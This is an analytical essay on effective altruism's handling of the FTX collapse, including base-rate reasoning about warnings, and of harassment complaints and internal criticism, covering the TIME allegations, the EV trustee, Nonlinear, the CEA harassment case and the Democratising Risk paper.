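MacAskill's main explanation is that he made an ordinary error. The people who left Alameda had predicted that it would fail. When it and FTX made billions, many of them concluded that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. During 2022, MacAskill writes, former critics advised the Future Fund, accepted a grant from it or traded on FTX. One person who had left Alameda recalled in 2023 having "conceded epistemic defeat" before the collapse. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave FTX a 1.3% chance of defaulting on customer funds over the year. Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, had invested in FTX.

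A reply to MacAskill called the behaviour of these former critics meaningless as evidence, because anyone who stayed friendly with FTX also stayed close to its money. That objection applies to people who took grants, but not to people who kept much of their savings on the exchange, since they had good reason to withdraw the money if they thought it was unsafe.

The investors' mistake is a weaker excuse than it looks, because investors have less reason to look for fraud than a charity that relies on their judgment. Suppose a venture capital firm can put $1 million into a start-up that has an even chance of failing honestly and an even chance of returning $10 million. The average return is $5 million. If there is also a 10% chance that the company is a fraud and will return nothing, the average falls to $4.5 million, and the firm still invests. The firm loses the same $1 million whether the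 company fails honestly or is a fraud. A charity that vouches for the founder could also lose its reputation and have to repay grants it has already spent.

The charities also could not rely on the investors to have checked how FTX was run. FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer, and according to a reply to the early employee's post, nobody had asked its auditors to examine its internal controls. MacAskill now thinks that knowing how badly FTX was run would have helped far more than knowing what people thought of its founder. The theft was secret, but anyone about to receive millions could have asked who sat on the board, and a refusal to answer would have been a warning.

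*Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, a New Yorker article, argues that leaders could not have foreseen the collapse but had every incentive to ignore warnings. Dependence on Bankman-Fried's money helps explain their behaviour in 2022, when the Future Fund was paying for much of the movement. It explains less about 2018, when he was not yet a major donor and Alameda looked like a failure. The leaders who discounted the complaints then more likely trusted him as a friend and promising recruit. Others kept quiet because they hoped for future jobs. One early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement, and his closeness to MacAskill, discouraged people from speaking, especially if they wanted to work at EA organisations. Hirschman's theory predicts this kind of silence among people who depend on a group.

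Deference made the problem worse, because each person could reasonably assume that someone better placed had checked. Members relied on MacAskill's good opinion, and MacAskill seems to have relied on Beckstead, the investors and FTX's success. Before MacAskill became an adviser to the Future Fund, he asked a successful cryptocurrency investor about Bankman-Fried, who replied, "He is a god."

Nobody had the job of investigating concerns about Bankman-Fried. One member took some concerns to CEA's Community Health team, which was understaffed and dealt mainly with conflicts between individuals. Before the collapse, someone posted in a Slack channel for EA leaders that Bankman-Fried had a very bad reputation in some circles and that it might get much worse. The poster assumed that people working on public relations already knew and were handling it. Beckstead was the obvious person to look into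 the concerns, but he ran the foundation that Bankman-Fried funded.

Other warnings were never combined. A reply to *Personal reflections on FTX* describes worries in 2021 unrelated to the Alameda dispute, including reckless spending and FTX's purchases of its own token to hold up the price. The writer had estimated a 10% annual chance that customers would lose money, then lowered it to 5% in March 2022. The writer told one person all of this, but that person later forgot most of it. Others were too busy to talk or afraid to share sensitive information.

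Outside the movement, a cryptocurrency trader told a friend in August 2022 that Bankman-Fried came across as "a bit evil" and that hardly anything separated FTX from Alameda. The friend repeated this in a reply to *A personal statement on FTX* (MacAskill, 2022). The trader had identified the weakness that made the theft possible, yet he still lost most of his savings on FTX. Pooling the warnings might therefore not have revealed the fraud, since people with good evidence did not act on it even to protect themselves. But it would have shown that staff had accused Bankman-Fried of lying to investors and that his two companies were too close, which was reason enough to ask to see the books.

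### How much a warning should count

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of companies like FTX are frauds. Suppose also that former staff give warnings like those of 2018 about 60% of frauds and 15% of honest firms, since founders of honest firms fall out too. Out of 10,000 companies, 100 are frauds, and 60 of those attract a warning. Of the 9,900 honest firms, 1,485 do. The chance that a company with a warning is a fraud is therefore:

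60 ÷ (60 + 1,485) = 3.9%

A warning makes fraud about four times as likely, but 96 out of 100 companies with such a warning are still honest. Anyone who publicly accused one of their founders of fraud would almost certainly be wrong.

It would still be worth checking. EV eventually paid FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, and a 3.9% chance of having to repay that much is an expected loss of roughly $1 million. If a $50,000 investigation would catch half of all frauds, it would save about $500,000 on average. At the original 1% it would still save about $134,000, so a charity expecting gifts on this scale should investigate even if it has heard nothing bad. The early employee reached the same conclusion for different reasons, preferring routine checks to checks prompted by warning signs.

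The result depends heavily on the starting figure and on whether the warnings are independent:

| Share of such companies that are frauds | After one warning | After two independent warnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.9% | 13.9% |
| 5% | 17.4% | 45.7% |

Cryptocurrency was a poorly regulated industry, so 5% may be nearer the truth. But several people's accounts of the same walkout are not independent warnings. The worries of 2021 came from separate information, so someone who had heard about both those and the walkout should have been much more concerned than someone who had heard about only one.

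The same arithmetic shows that trusting investors too much can more than cancel out a warning. Suppose that someone who has heard one warning thinks a leading firm is five times as likely to back an honest company as a fraudulent one. Once Sequoia invests, that person's estimate of the chance of fraud falls from 3.9% to 0.8%, lower than before the warning. If investors barely screen for fraud, the estimate should have stayed close to 3.9%. Much of the disagreement about whether MacAskill's judgement was reasonable is about how strong Sequoia's investment was as evidence that FTX was honest.

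### Extreme risks and EA ideas

In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it, with some caveats, and did not rule out taking it repeatedly. After ten rounds the average outcome is about 1.22 Earths (1.02 to the power of 10), but the chance that anything survives is roughly 1 in 840 (0.51 to the power of 10). The average is above one only because ten wins in a row would produce 1,024 Earths.

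Ellison gave similar evidence at the trial, testifying that Bankman-Fried had said he would toss a coin if one side would destroy the world and the other would make it more than twice as good. She also said he thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit with utilitarianism, and that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal. She was cooperating with prosecutors and hoping for a lighter sentence, but his public remarks support her account of the coin toss.

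EA isn't solely responsible for these views, since Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian before he met MacAskill, but it gave him a reason to seek a fortune and an argument for taking risks with it. A second million adds less to a rich person's comfort than the first, but it can buy almost as many bed nets, so donors have less reason than other people to avoid risk. That argument stops working when one donor supplies a large share of a movement's money, because many projects then fail together if the money is lost, and it never justified risking customers' money.

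Prominent effective altruists had rejected the idea that good ends excuse misconduct well before FTX collapsed. In a November 2022 statement, MacAskill pointed to passages in his own book *What We Owe the Future* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, to CEA's guiding principles, and to an essay in which Karnofsky called maximisation "perilous". Years before the collapse, someone had shared on Facebook an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that people shouldn't break moral rules for the greater good because they fool themselves too easily. Bankman-Fried commented that this was obvious.

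MacAskill doubts that a calculation led to the fraud. He told Clearer Thinking that he had half expected the trial to produce a spreadsheet weighing the fraud's costs and benefits, but none appeared. He was influenced by Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor who studies white-collar crime and finds that offenders often drift into it without much thought. MacAskill also argues that the fraud was a disaster even by utilitarian standards, but this is a weak argument against calculation, because a person can calculate and get the answer badly wrong. One critic, replying to *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF and EA*, complained that MacAskill had ignored the evidence from court in his other interview, and saw a clear link between the fraud and a crude version of EA that only maximises.

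Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed MacAskill for Clearer Thinking, suggests that Bankman-Fried may feel little empathy or guilt. Bankman-Fried once wrote that he didn't "really have a soul". A lack of empathy or guilt might explain his conduct, but not that of Singh, whom acquaintances described to MacAskill as kind and honest. Another theory is that EA itself leads people to commit fraud. One reply to MacAskill claimed that effective altruists, a tiny share of the population, had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history. That figure rests on very few cases, and a movement that sends ambitious people into finance gives them more opportunities to commit fraud.

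The most likely role of EA ideas was to make large risks seem admirable, while the warnings against breaking rules were confined to books and essays. MacAskill admits that he used to treat the objection to crude utilitarianism as an afterthought when he presented EA. He now thinks that effective altruists should follow ordinary rules more strictly than other people do, like a driver who keeps to 30 miles an hour where everyone else does 35. Someone replied that most of them had been driving carefully all along, but that Bankman-Fried had been doing 60 and the people who saw him had not made him slow down.

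## Harassment and mistreatment cases and how complaints were handled

Julia Wise had received harassment complaints at CEA since 2016, later as part of its Community Health team, whereas nobody in effective altruism had the job of investigating Sam Bankman-Fried. Four cases that became public between 2023 and 2026 show how a complaint moved from the person who first heard it to whoever finally acted. All four came out because somebody was dissatisfied, so they are a poor guide to how complaints are typically handled.

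### The Community Health team's record

*The community health team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (Wise, 2022) explained the team's methods six months before the first of these cases became public. When a complainant allowed it, Wise told the accused about the complaint and heard both accounts. The two people usually agreed on the basic facts but often disagreed about what those facts meant. Wise could then do nothing, talk to the accused about their behaviour, keep them out of CEA's events, or tell other organisations. The team very rarely warned the public.

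Some complainants did not want the accused to know they had spoken. Wise gave the example of "Steve", a composite of several real people. His former partner said he had intimidated her during an argument, and people in a place where he used to live complained of pushy behaviour, but none of them would let Wise tell him who they were. When he applied to EA Global, she turned him down and could not tell him why. Wise acknowledged that a court would never do this, and that hearing from the accused sometimes greatly changed her view of a case.

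Some universities break a complainant's confidence when other people may be at risk. Wise refused to, because she thought people would stop telling her things if she did. As a result, the team sometimes heard alarming reports that it could do almost nothing about.

Wise also summarised the 19 cases that the team had handled in about a year. She kept two people out of CEA's conferences, one of whom had physically endangered another member and sent threatening messages. In another case, a member reported a sexual assault from years before. The two people were already in a restorative justice programme, and the victim did not want the attacker removed or named. Wise met the attacker and said she would warn others if it happened again. She took no action in several cases, including one in which the accuser seemed more at fault.

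A few of the 19 cases involved advice to funders, which creates a conflict for anyone thinking of confiding in the team. A member replying to Wise's post quoted a 2021 email in which Wise explained that funders asked for her impressions of people, so it was hard to keep what she heard in complaints separate from what funders heard. That may have changed since, but a complainant who had also behaved badly, or who feared seeming difficult, had reason to hesitate.

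### Seven women's accounts in *TIME*

In November 2022 a young AI researcher wrote on the EA Forum that the movement's culture was hostile to women. A man had sexually harassed her, though she chose not to describe the incident publicly. She also wrote that men, some of them influential, often pressed women to join polyamorous relationships. One commenter called the post bigoted against polyamorous people, and another wrote that it would "pollute the epistemic environment", meaning it would make clear thinking harder. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, a Forum post, quotes Bloomberg's report that readers strongly downvoted her post and that she eventually removed it.

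Anonymous readers can thus bury a complaint without answering it. Some who voted against her may have objected only to what she wrote about polyamory, but neither she nor any other woman deciding whether to post could tell them apart from readers who did not want to hear about harassment.

Three months later, TIME published allegations by her and six other women, ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and checked the accounts against documents from the time and with people the women had confided in. Most of the women asked for anonymity because a small number of people control jobs in the movement. Several found the community's response as upsetting as the misconduct. Psychologists call this kind of further harm institutional betrayal when an institution causes it.

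*TIME* described in detail one complaint from a shared house in San Francisco that hosted EA events and where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. In late 2021 a woman accused one of the house's two leaders, her former boyfriend, of sexual misconduct. She told the other leader, a woman, who said he had once climbed into her own bed without her consent. He denied both allegations, saying that the first had come up only months after a messy breakup and that his co-leader was using the accusations to keep control of the house.

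The residents opened a shared document to decide what to do. One of them estimated that 1–10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and that the chance of living with someone who had done something horrible was therefore between 27% and 96%. Those figures correspond to a group of about 31 people (1 − 0.99^31 ≈ 27% and 1 − 0.9^31 ≈ 96%). But the residents needed to know whether this man had done what the two women alleged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of men have committed such an act, and that an accusation like this is 20 times as likely against a guilty man as against an innocent one. The accusation then raises the probability that he is guilty from 5% to a little over 50% (odds of 1 to 19 become 20 to 19). The multiplier of 20 is a guess, and only an inquiry into the facts could have improved it.

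Instead, a resident suggested a mediator, a product manager known for handling such disputes. According to the female co-leader, the mediator said that the worst possible outcome was the destruction of the man's career and that nobody should ever go to the police. The mediator recommended that both leaders step down, although only the man had been accused. In the end, only he stepped down. The mediator told *TIME* that others had distorted her words, and that she often advises against involving the police because it can traumatise people again. In another dispute, the mediator was dating the accused man when she recommended what should happen to him. She said she did not consider that an official mediation. Both women in the San Francisco case filed police reports, but *TIME* could not find out what the police did.

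The house had no formal tie to any EA organisation, and members disputed how much the seven accounts had to do with the movement. Wise asked *TIME* how anyone could tell a community problem from a Bay Area problem. But many of these people met through EA, and several of the women believed that the accused could affect their careers. In *Why I Spoke to TIME Magazine*, one of the magazine's sources alleged that an AI community in Silicon Valley had retaliated against her for reporting harm, and blamed a lack of effective ways to police conduct there.

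### The trustee

One of the seven accounts was about a trustee of EV's British charity. The woman told *TIME* that an influential man had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, that she was surprised to find she would be staying in his home, and that he had made an explicitly sexual remark to her. The trustee later said that they had been friends who talked openly about sex, that he had recommended her for the job but had no say in the hiring, and that he had failed to see how much power he held. He apologised to her, and recalled four other occasions when he had expressed attraction to someone in a way he now regretted.

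The woman had reported him to Wise in 2021, several years after the incident and about a year after he joined the board. Wise worked at CEA, whose legal parent was EV, and was also his friend. She told the woman about the friendship, and they went ahead because neither could think of a better option. Wise spoke to him and some of his colleagues, he apologised, and the woman wrote that she felt relieved.

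So far the process had given the complainant roughly what she asked for. But Wise then learned of other incidents, some of them from the trustee himself, and treated them separately although together they formed a pattern. In late 2022, the trustee told Wise that he had recently made another woman uncomfortable. Wise did not contact the woman, and she told her own manager part of the story. She also told one of the trustee's colleagues at his research institute, who was a trustee too, but their conversation was about the risk at the institute, and Wise does not remember whether the board came up.

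On 3 February 2023, after reading the article, Wise told the boards of both EV charities. The trustee resigned on 11 February. The Charity Commission's report on EV, *Charity inquiry* (2024), records that the remaining trustees reported the matter the next day. A Forum user asked whether anyone would have investigated the trustee without the article. Wise answered that she hoped she would eventually have seen that there was more to do, but she might not have.

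The four remaining board members, including Zabel and Beckstead, announced an investigation by an outside law firm. Its findings went to the two EV boards, which published their conclusions in January 2024, almost a year after the resignation. They found that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that several of them had been upset. He had continued after Wise told him that his behaviour was inappropriate, and in at least one case he had kept trying to contact a woman who had asked him to stop. He said this last finding confused him, but he accepted that the overall picture was broadly accurate.

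The boards banned him from EV's events, jobs and workspaces for two years, starting from his resignation, so nearly half the ban had passed when they announced it. They also required him to take training on sexual misconduct. The ban covered only EV's projects, which were about to become independent. The boards acknowledged that these projects would set their own policies without having all the facts.

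They found that the Community Health team had made important but unintentional mistakes, and decided against disciplining anyone. They had no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise, but nobody had set rules for handing over a friend's case or for telling the board, and few people checked her decisions. The team had to write such rules, and a caseworker now gets a second opinion on important cases. EV also revised its misconduct policy, one of the reforms its American chief executive reviewed in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*.

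Only the boards and their lawyers read the law firm's full report, because several interviewees had asked the investigators to protect their anonymity. Outsiders therefore cannot check the reasoning, and the boards advised readers to change their opinions less than they would with the full evidence. Members then argued about how to judge the trustee's character. A man who had collaborated with him wrote that the trustee had failed to read other people's feelings and clearly did not fit the pattern of a narcissistic, manipulative offender. Another member replied that a man who charms his male peers and harasses junior women would get the same reference. If both kinds of man would get it equally often, it should not change anyone's estimate of which kind the trustee is. Someone defending the reference thought it was still some evidence, since few people had written anything like it for Bankman-Fried.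 People who had worked under the trustee would be better witnesses than his peers.

### Nonlinear

Nonlinear is a small organisation that supports AI safety projects. Its founders lived and travelled abroad with their staff, so employees depended on them for housing and companionship as well as pay. In September 2023 a member of the team that runs LessWrong, a forum popular with effective altruists, published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*. Its main sources were two pseudonymous former employees.

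They alleged that the founders had paid them about $1,000 a month plus room, board and travel, discouraged contact with people outside the group, asked them to do illegal things, and made them afraid of retaliation if they complained. One also said that nobody would get her vegan food while she was ill abroad. The founders disputed much of this. They asked for a week to gather evidence before publication, and when the investigator refused, one of them threatened to sue for libel.

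In December the founders published *Nonlinear's Evidence*, a long rebuttal with screenshots of messages. They argued that the board and travel were worth several times the cash pay, that the employees had agreed to the arrangement, and that the household had offered the sick employee vegan food. They also attacked one employee's honesty. Some readers changed their minds about particular allegations, while others thought a large set of screenshots chosen by the employer did little to answer the claim that staff had been frightened and dependent.

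That month a pseudonymous writer argued in *Effective Aspersions* that the investigation had been unfair. The writer said a newspaper would have allowed the week's delay, since a retraction rarely undoes the damage of an accusation. The investigator had admitted in his own post that he had searched for negative information and was not offering a balanced picture, and he had paid each of the two sources $5,000. He had also received evidence about the vegan food shortly before publication and published anyway. His defenders replied that the sources feared pressure during any delay, and that he had already interviewed the founders.

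The investigator's refusal to delay publication by a week is hard to defend, because the alleged events were well in the past and nobody needed immediate protection. Waiting could also have strengthened the case, since accusations are more convincing if they hold up after the accused have replied. But the libel threat gave the investigator some reason to believe that his sources' fear was justified. The threat was weak evidence about the original allegations, because honest people also threaten to sue when they think someone is about to publish falsehoods about them.

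The investigator had written that some people hoped the Community Health team would pursue justice for them. Chana Messinger, a manager on the team, answered that it did not see justice as its mission, and that protecting people from bullies was only sometimes part of its work. She agreed that the team was not "the EA police", and said it rarely published findings because this took a great deal of time and could hurt the people involved. But she disagreed that the team rarely used what it knew, saying that it routinely advised other organisations.

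Commenters pointed out that cases the team handles well tend to stay private, so the public sees mostly failures. This also means outsiders have to trust that the team handles other cases well. Nobody had the authority to make Nonlinear or its former employees produce documents, and no neutral body seems to have ruled on the dispute. Instead, thousands of readers judged the founders and the two employees, and most of those readers read only part of the evidence.

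### The document at CEA

The fourth case took place inside CEA, which by then had seen the trustee affair at close quarters. In *CEA’s response to sexual harassment*, published in February 2026, a former employee who had helped to organise EA Global described what happened after she suffered a rape unconnected with her work:

- November 2024: A male colleague wrote a long document about her and other people. It described the rape as "sex", speculated about her mental health, and mentioned two occasions when he had asked her out. He sent it to CEA's human resources (HR) staff, the chief executive, his own manager and two other colleagues.
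- Following months: One recipient secretly told her about the document and read parts of it aloud. She contacted the Community Health team, which, as she understood it, tried to step in until CEA told it to stay out of an HR matter. At least 11 of about 50 staff eventually had access to the document.
- August 2025: She complained to CEA's legal team, about nine months after the colleague had circulated the document. Nobody had taken any step to protect her.
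- October 2025: An outside lawyer concluded that the document met the definition of harassment. CEA imposed a no-contact order but let both of them attend the same events and use the same office, and staff suggested separate walking routes and mealtimes. She resigned and appealed to the board.
- After the appeal: An investigator appointed by the board found that it was sexual harassment under British equality law, and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The colleague left, the chief executive apologised in writing, and she reached a settlement.

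CEA's chief executive replied publicly with another apology, for his own failure as well as his staff's. He explained that the colleague had written the document to complain about somebody's behaviour. CEA had to keep such complaints confidential and avoid retaliating against the complainant, so managers concentrated on the colleague's concerns and missed the harm in what he had written about her. The chief executive called this a significant error and said that CEA should have investigated without waiting for her to act. The law limited what else he could say.

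She found this explanation illogical, since CEA had shared the supposedly confidential document with at least 11 people. Another commenter noted that the duties of confidentiality and serious investigation applied to her as well. The explanation is believable for the first few days, when an HR officer might have concentrated on the complaint that came with the document, but it does not explain why none of the recipients raised a concern over nine months, or why CEA did so little even after the outside lawyer's finding. The board's investigator rejected CEA's culture of frankness between staff and managers as an excuse.

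The internal inquiry was badly designed. CEA's own lawyers conducted the interviews, although the chief executive was among those who had read the document and done nothing. CEA's policy allowed managers to be disciplined for ignoring suspected harassment, but the lawyers did not investigate the managers. They later said that doing so would have delayed a decision the complainant needed quickly. They did not let her see the document before the decision. They assessed whether the conduct was harassment, but not whether it was sexual harassment, because, they said, she had not asked them to.

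It is unclear why CEA acted much more firmly after the appeal. The complainant wondered whether the second report had shown leaders how serious the matter was, or whether they were responding to her plan to write about it. A more senior man in the community had also contacted the chief executive on her behalf. The second report would have been reason enough, because an employer with a finding of sexual harassment on file faces a stronger legal claim than one with a finding only of harassment. Her settlement ruled out a tribunal claim, so no court has ruled on the case. CEA paid for her lawyer and did not ask her to keep quiet, which her lawyer found unusual.

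CEA has since hired an experienced HR manager, begun training staff, and adopted a policy on personal and professional relationships. The former employee welcomed the new manager but doubted that the policy would help, because CEA had already rewritten its harassment policy after an earlier case. She has a point, since the document's author had sent it to the designated contacts for complaints, who did not need a clearer rule to recognise a problem. The chief executive had been running EV's American charity when its board published the findings about the trustee, ten months before he received the document. He now says that training alone won't be enough and that CEA needs staff who act on problems without waiting for a complaint.

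### Four ways to complain

| Channel | Power over the accused | What happened | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Community Health team | Can bar people from CEA's events and advise other organisations | EV's boards learned in February 2023 of a complaint made in 2021 | Belongs to one of the organisations it may need to challenge |
| Employer's HR and legal staff | Can separate, discipline or dismiss employees | No protection for nine months, then a finding in about two | Answers to managers who may be involved |
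| Volunteer investigator | Only publicity | Two detailed and conflicting accounts, three months apart | Cannot demand evidence or settle a dispute |
| Press | Only publicity | The trustee resigned eight days after the article | Covers few cases, often with anonymous sources |

The press was the fastest of these channels, but it depended on the others. *TIME* could not force anyone to resign. Its article had an effect because Wise recognised the incident and a board had the power to investigate. Publication did not resolve the San Francisco case, where no board existed.

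The Community Health team can be useful when both people are members of the community and neither employs the other. It knows the people, can ask questions discreetly, and may notice when several minor complaints concern the same person. Its main sanction is exclusion from CEA's events. CEA's chief executive also used this power in 2026, when he refused to let Manifund recruit at the events after it hired Caroline Ellison. The team has little power over employers, including CEA itself. When it tried to help the woman at CEA, other CEA staff turned it away. Organisers of EA groups in cities and countries can still ask the team for help, according to *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*.

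HR departments have the most power to protect a complainant, because they can move the accused to another office or dismiss them. But they work for the employer, whose legal interests may differ from the complainant's. This matters most when the complaint involves senior managers, in which case the board needs to choose an outside investigator who conducts the interviews as well as writing the opinion. The appeal at CEA came close to this and produced the clearest finding in any of the four cases, but it took place only after the complainant had given up her job.

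In three of the four cases, someone also had a conflict of interest. Wise was the trustee's friend and worked for a charity under EV, the mediator was dating an accused man, and CEA's lawyers were examining a failure that involved CEA's own chief executive. They may all have acted in good faith. In a small community, a complaint will often reach a friend or colleague of the accused, so the rule for passing it to someone else has to exist beforehand.

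### Fairness to the accused

The Nonlinear founders could read the allegations and answer them in public. Steve could not, because Wise had promised confidentiality, and neither could most of the men accused in *TIME*, whose names the women had asked the magazine to withhold. Anonymity protected those men's reputations, but it left other men in the movement open to suspicion and gave women no warning about the accused.

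A complaints team has to act on incomplete evidence, and how sure it should be depends on the penalty. Suppose *p* is the chance that an accusation is true, *h* is the harm that a penalty prevents if it is true, and *c* is the harm the penalty does if it is false. Acting does more good than harm when:

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *h*)

If quietly turning someone away from a conference would prevent 4 units of harm if they are guilty and do them 1 unit of harm if they are innocent, the team should act when the chance that they are guilty is above 20%. If publicly naming the same person would prevent the same harm but do them 16 units of harm if they are innocent, the team should wait until that chance is above 80%. This supports Wise's practice of quietly excluding people on evidence that would not justify a public warning.

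The formula fails if the team's estimate of *p* comes from only one side. The team could improve the estimate without naming the complainant by telling the accused the general kind of behaviour alleged, and by having an unconnected person review the file. Neither would always work, because in a group of twenty people even a general description may reveal who complained. Secret exclusions should therefore expire or be reviewed after a fixed period, so that a mistaken one does not last for years.

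Sympathy can also distort the process in the other direction. The former CEA employee thought the legal team focused too much on her colleague's intentions and took his word about them. Intent matters in choosing a penalty, since someone who did not realise they were causing harm may be easier to correct, but it matters much less in deciding whether a complainant should have to share an office with that person.

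### The missing baseline

Nobody knows whether harassment is more common in effective altruism than in similar communities. In 2022 Wise thought that the movement was not very different from others, as far as she could tell. *EA sexual harassment*, a 2026 Forum post, tried to estimate a rate. It counted between three and six of the 19 cases as clearly involving sexual misconduct, in a community of 4,700 to 10,000 people, which gives 0.03–0.13% a year. Each year Harvard, Stanford and MIT receive reports equal to about 0.6–2% of their populations and open formal investigations equal to 0.09–0.17%. The post concluded that the evidence does not support the common belief that EA is unusually bad.

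These figures compare reports, which depend on how willing people are to come forward. If 1% of people at a university and 1% of people in EA experienced harassment each year, but 60% of victims reported it at the university and 6% did in EA, the official rates would be 0.6% and 0.06%, both within the ranges in the post. The author gave a similar example from Durham University in England, which rose to or near the top of the national rankings for reported sexual assault after making assaults easier to report. The former CEA employee wrote that many women in the movement had told her about harassment they had never reported to the Community Health team. The publicly known cases are also too few and too unusual to show how common harassment is.

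A more basic disagreement is whether the comparison matters. An organiser of EA events replied to the post that members don't judge their donations or diets by what the average person does, and shouldn't judge harassment that way. She said she would still spend her time reducing harassment if 8% of people at her events had experienced it, compared with 10% at other events. But she conceded that the comparison would matter if her events were far above or far below the norm. The author answered that universities' methods would probably work in EA if harassment were much more common there than at universities, but probably not otherwise.

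Both arguments are reasonable, but they only address how often harassment occurs. The long delays in the trustee's case and at CEA would have been failures even in a community with very little harassment. CEA could also publish how long complaints take and who decides them without knowing how common harassment is.

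## How internal critics were treated

The complainants in those cases wanted protection from a particular person. Other members have wanted to change how the movement thinks or who holds power in it. EA says it welcomes their criticism, and often it does. By 2025 the EA Forum had about 490 posts tagged as criticism of effective altruism, some of which had scored hundreds of points. It is less clear whether critics are still welcome when they depend on the people they criticise.

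### "Democratising Risk"

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the study of threats to human survival was not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. Cremer worked on the subject at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They thought their field was dominated by what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines a hope that technology will transform humanity, the aim of maximising total wellbeing, and a belief that the far future matters enormously. Someone with this outlook may count a permanent technological standstill as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, and may accept drastic measures to prevent one. Cremer and Kemp wanted clearer definitions, a wider range of researchers, and more democratic decisions about risk.

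Cremer described the paper's reception in a Forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*. More than 20 people had reviewed drafts, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Many gave careful criticism, but some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication. They said in private that anyone who criticised central figures in EA would be unable to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote that she and her co-author had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors". Other EA members thanked the pair privately, or said they agreed but did not want their names connected with the arguments.

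Funders replied publicly. William MacAskill wrote that the story pained him and offered to fund serious criticism. One grant-maker promised such a paper would not count against its authors, and another wrote that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds said the organisation wanted to support critiques.

The warnings were almost certainly real, although some readers doubted that anyone had given them. One thought only a cartoon villain would say such a thing, but then spoke to Cremer privately and concluded that people with a track record in the field had discouraged publication because of funding. Another member had heard the same advice several times from different people. A third suspected Cremer of exaggerating to win sympathy, but dropped the suspicion when her former adviser vouched for her.

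It is much less certain that funders would have punished anybody. A former CEA employee, who was about to join Open Philanthropy, had looked for a case of a funder doing so and found none. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had kept funding Cremer's institute and seemed to give Kemp's no money that it could cut. Cremer replied that her own dealings with Open Philanthropy also suggested that the fear was unfounded, but she was concerned that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs had acted on it anyway. A funder's promise not to punish critics does little to prevent this, because a supervisor can discourage a paper without asking the funder.

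The paper may also have met resistance because it was weak. In one of the most popular replies, a reader objected that it was too broad and skipped obvious counter-arguments, such as the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Another reader checked its claim that democracies make war less likely and found that the research it cited shows only that democracies seldom fight one another. These are good objections, and a reviewer who held them could reasonably have advised the authors to wait, but would have had no need to mention money.

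The popular reply went further and argued that funders have a responsibility to reduce the reach of wrong and harmful arguments. Several members objected, and one pointed out that people find it hard to separate the quality of research from their disagreement with its conclusions. Having more funders would help if they judged independently, because repeated rejection would then be better evidence that the work was poor.

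Cremer's post also did not mention that Émile Torres, by then a fierce opponent of the movement, had worked with Kemp on an early draft of the paper. When this came out, a commenter called the omission extremely deceptive. Cremer answered that she and Kemp had parted from Torres and rewritten the paper, and that the reviewers who objected to publication had not known of the connection. She admitted that one reason for the split was that many effective altruists would discount any argument with Torres's name on it. The omission makes her account less complete, but if the reviewers did not know about Torres, that connection does not explain the warnings about money.

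### Proposals to limit leaders' power

Cremer answered the funders' offers with *EA Structural Reforms*, a list of proposals that she sent them before making it public. She wrote that she would explain her reasons only if she got a clear signal that doing so was worth her time. Her reluctance is understandable after her experience with the paper, but it left funders to judge some drastic proposals without the arguments for them.

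| Proposal | How it would work | Likely difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblower protection | Legal, financial and social support for people who reveal information in the public interest | Someone must decide who qualifies |
| Less dependence on EA money | Each organisation halves its reliance on EA funders within five years | Outside funders may not share its aims |
| Collective funding decisions | Experts and randomly chosen members debate and vote, starting with small sums | Donors can refuse to take part |
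| Checks on grant committees | Random samples of members evaluate one committee's decisions | Members may not see confidential information |
| A yearly list of concerns | Members vote on their worries, and a central organisation promises beforehand to answer the top few | Voting can bury a minority's concern |

Cremer also wanted EA Global to replace friendly on-stage interviews with leaders with debates, and to explain whom it rejected and why.

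Collective funding attracted the most opposition. *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, a Forum post from January 2023, states the main objection in its title. If members voted to spend Dustin Moskovitz's fortune on something he opposed, he could stop giving. The objection doesn't apply to easier proposals, such as protecting whistleblowers or reporting grant-makers' conflicts of interest, which a movement could adopt without settling who owns the money.

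Cremer talked to people in charge, who acknowledged the problems, but she did not think the talks achieved much. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an essay published after FTX collapsed, she wrote that disagreeing with some of EA's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting". The following month, she and Kemp discussed the reforms in an interview on the podcast Critiques of EA (2023).

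### Prizes for criticism

In 2022 the movement held a contest for criticism of effective altruism. It drew 341 entries, and 31 of them shared $120,000. The prizes went mostly to essays that examined a particular calculation or policy, such as the model GiveWell uses to compare charities. One reader of the winning essays, replying to *How democratic is effective altruism really*, thought only four criticised effective altruism itself. One of the four was the scientist Michael Nielsen's "Notes on effective altruism", which won a second prize.

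Of the 31 entries the judges recognised, four (13%) made the more fundamental kind of criticism. The judges favoured milder criticism only if more than 13% of all entries, or about 44, were of the fundamental kind, and nobody seems to have counted. The same reader noted that the announcement had mostly asked for other things, which may explain any preference. The judges also gave a prize to an essay on CEA's mistakes and an honourable mention to one that criticised the contest.

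At least one entry, "The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest", warned about the risks of taking so much money from a few sources, including Sam Bankman-Fried, but did not predict a theft. It did not win a prize, though one judge recommended it to readers while disagreeing with parts of it.

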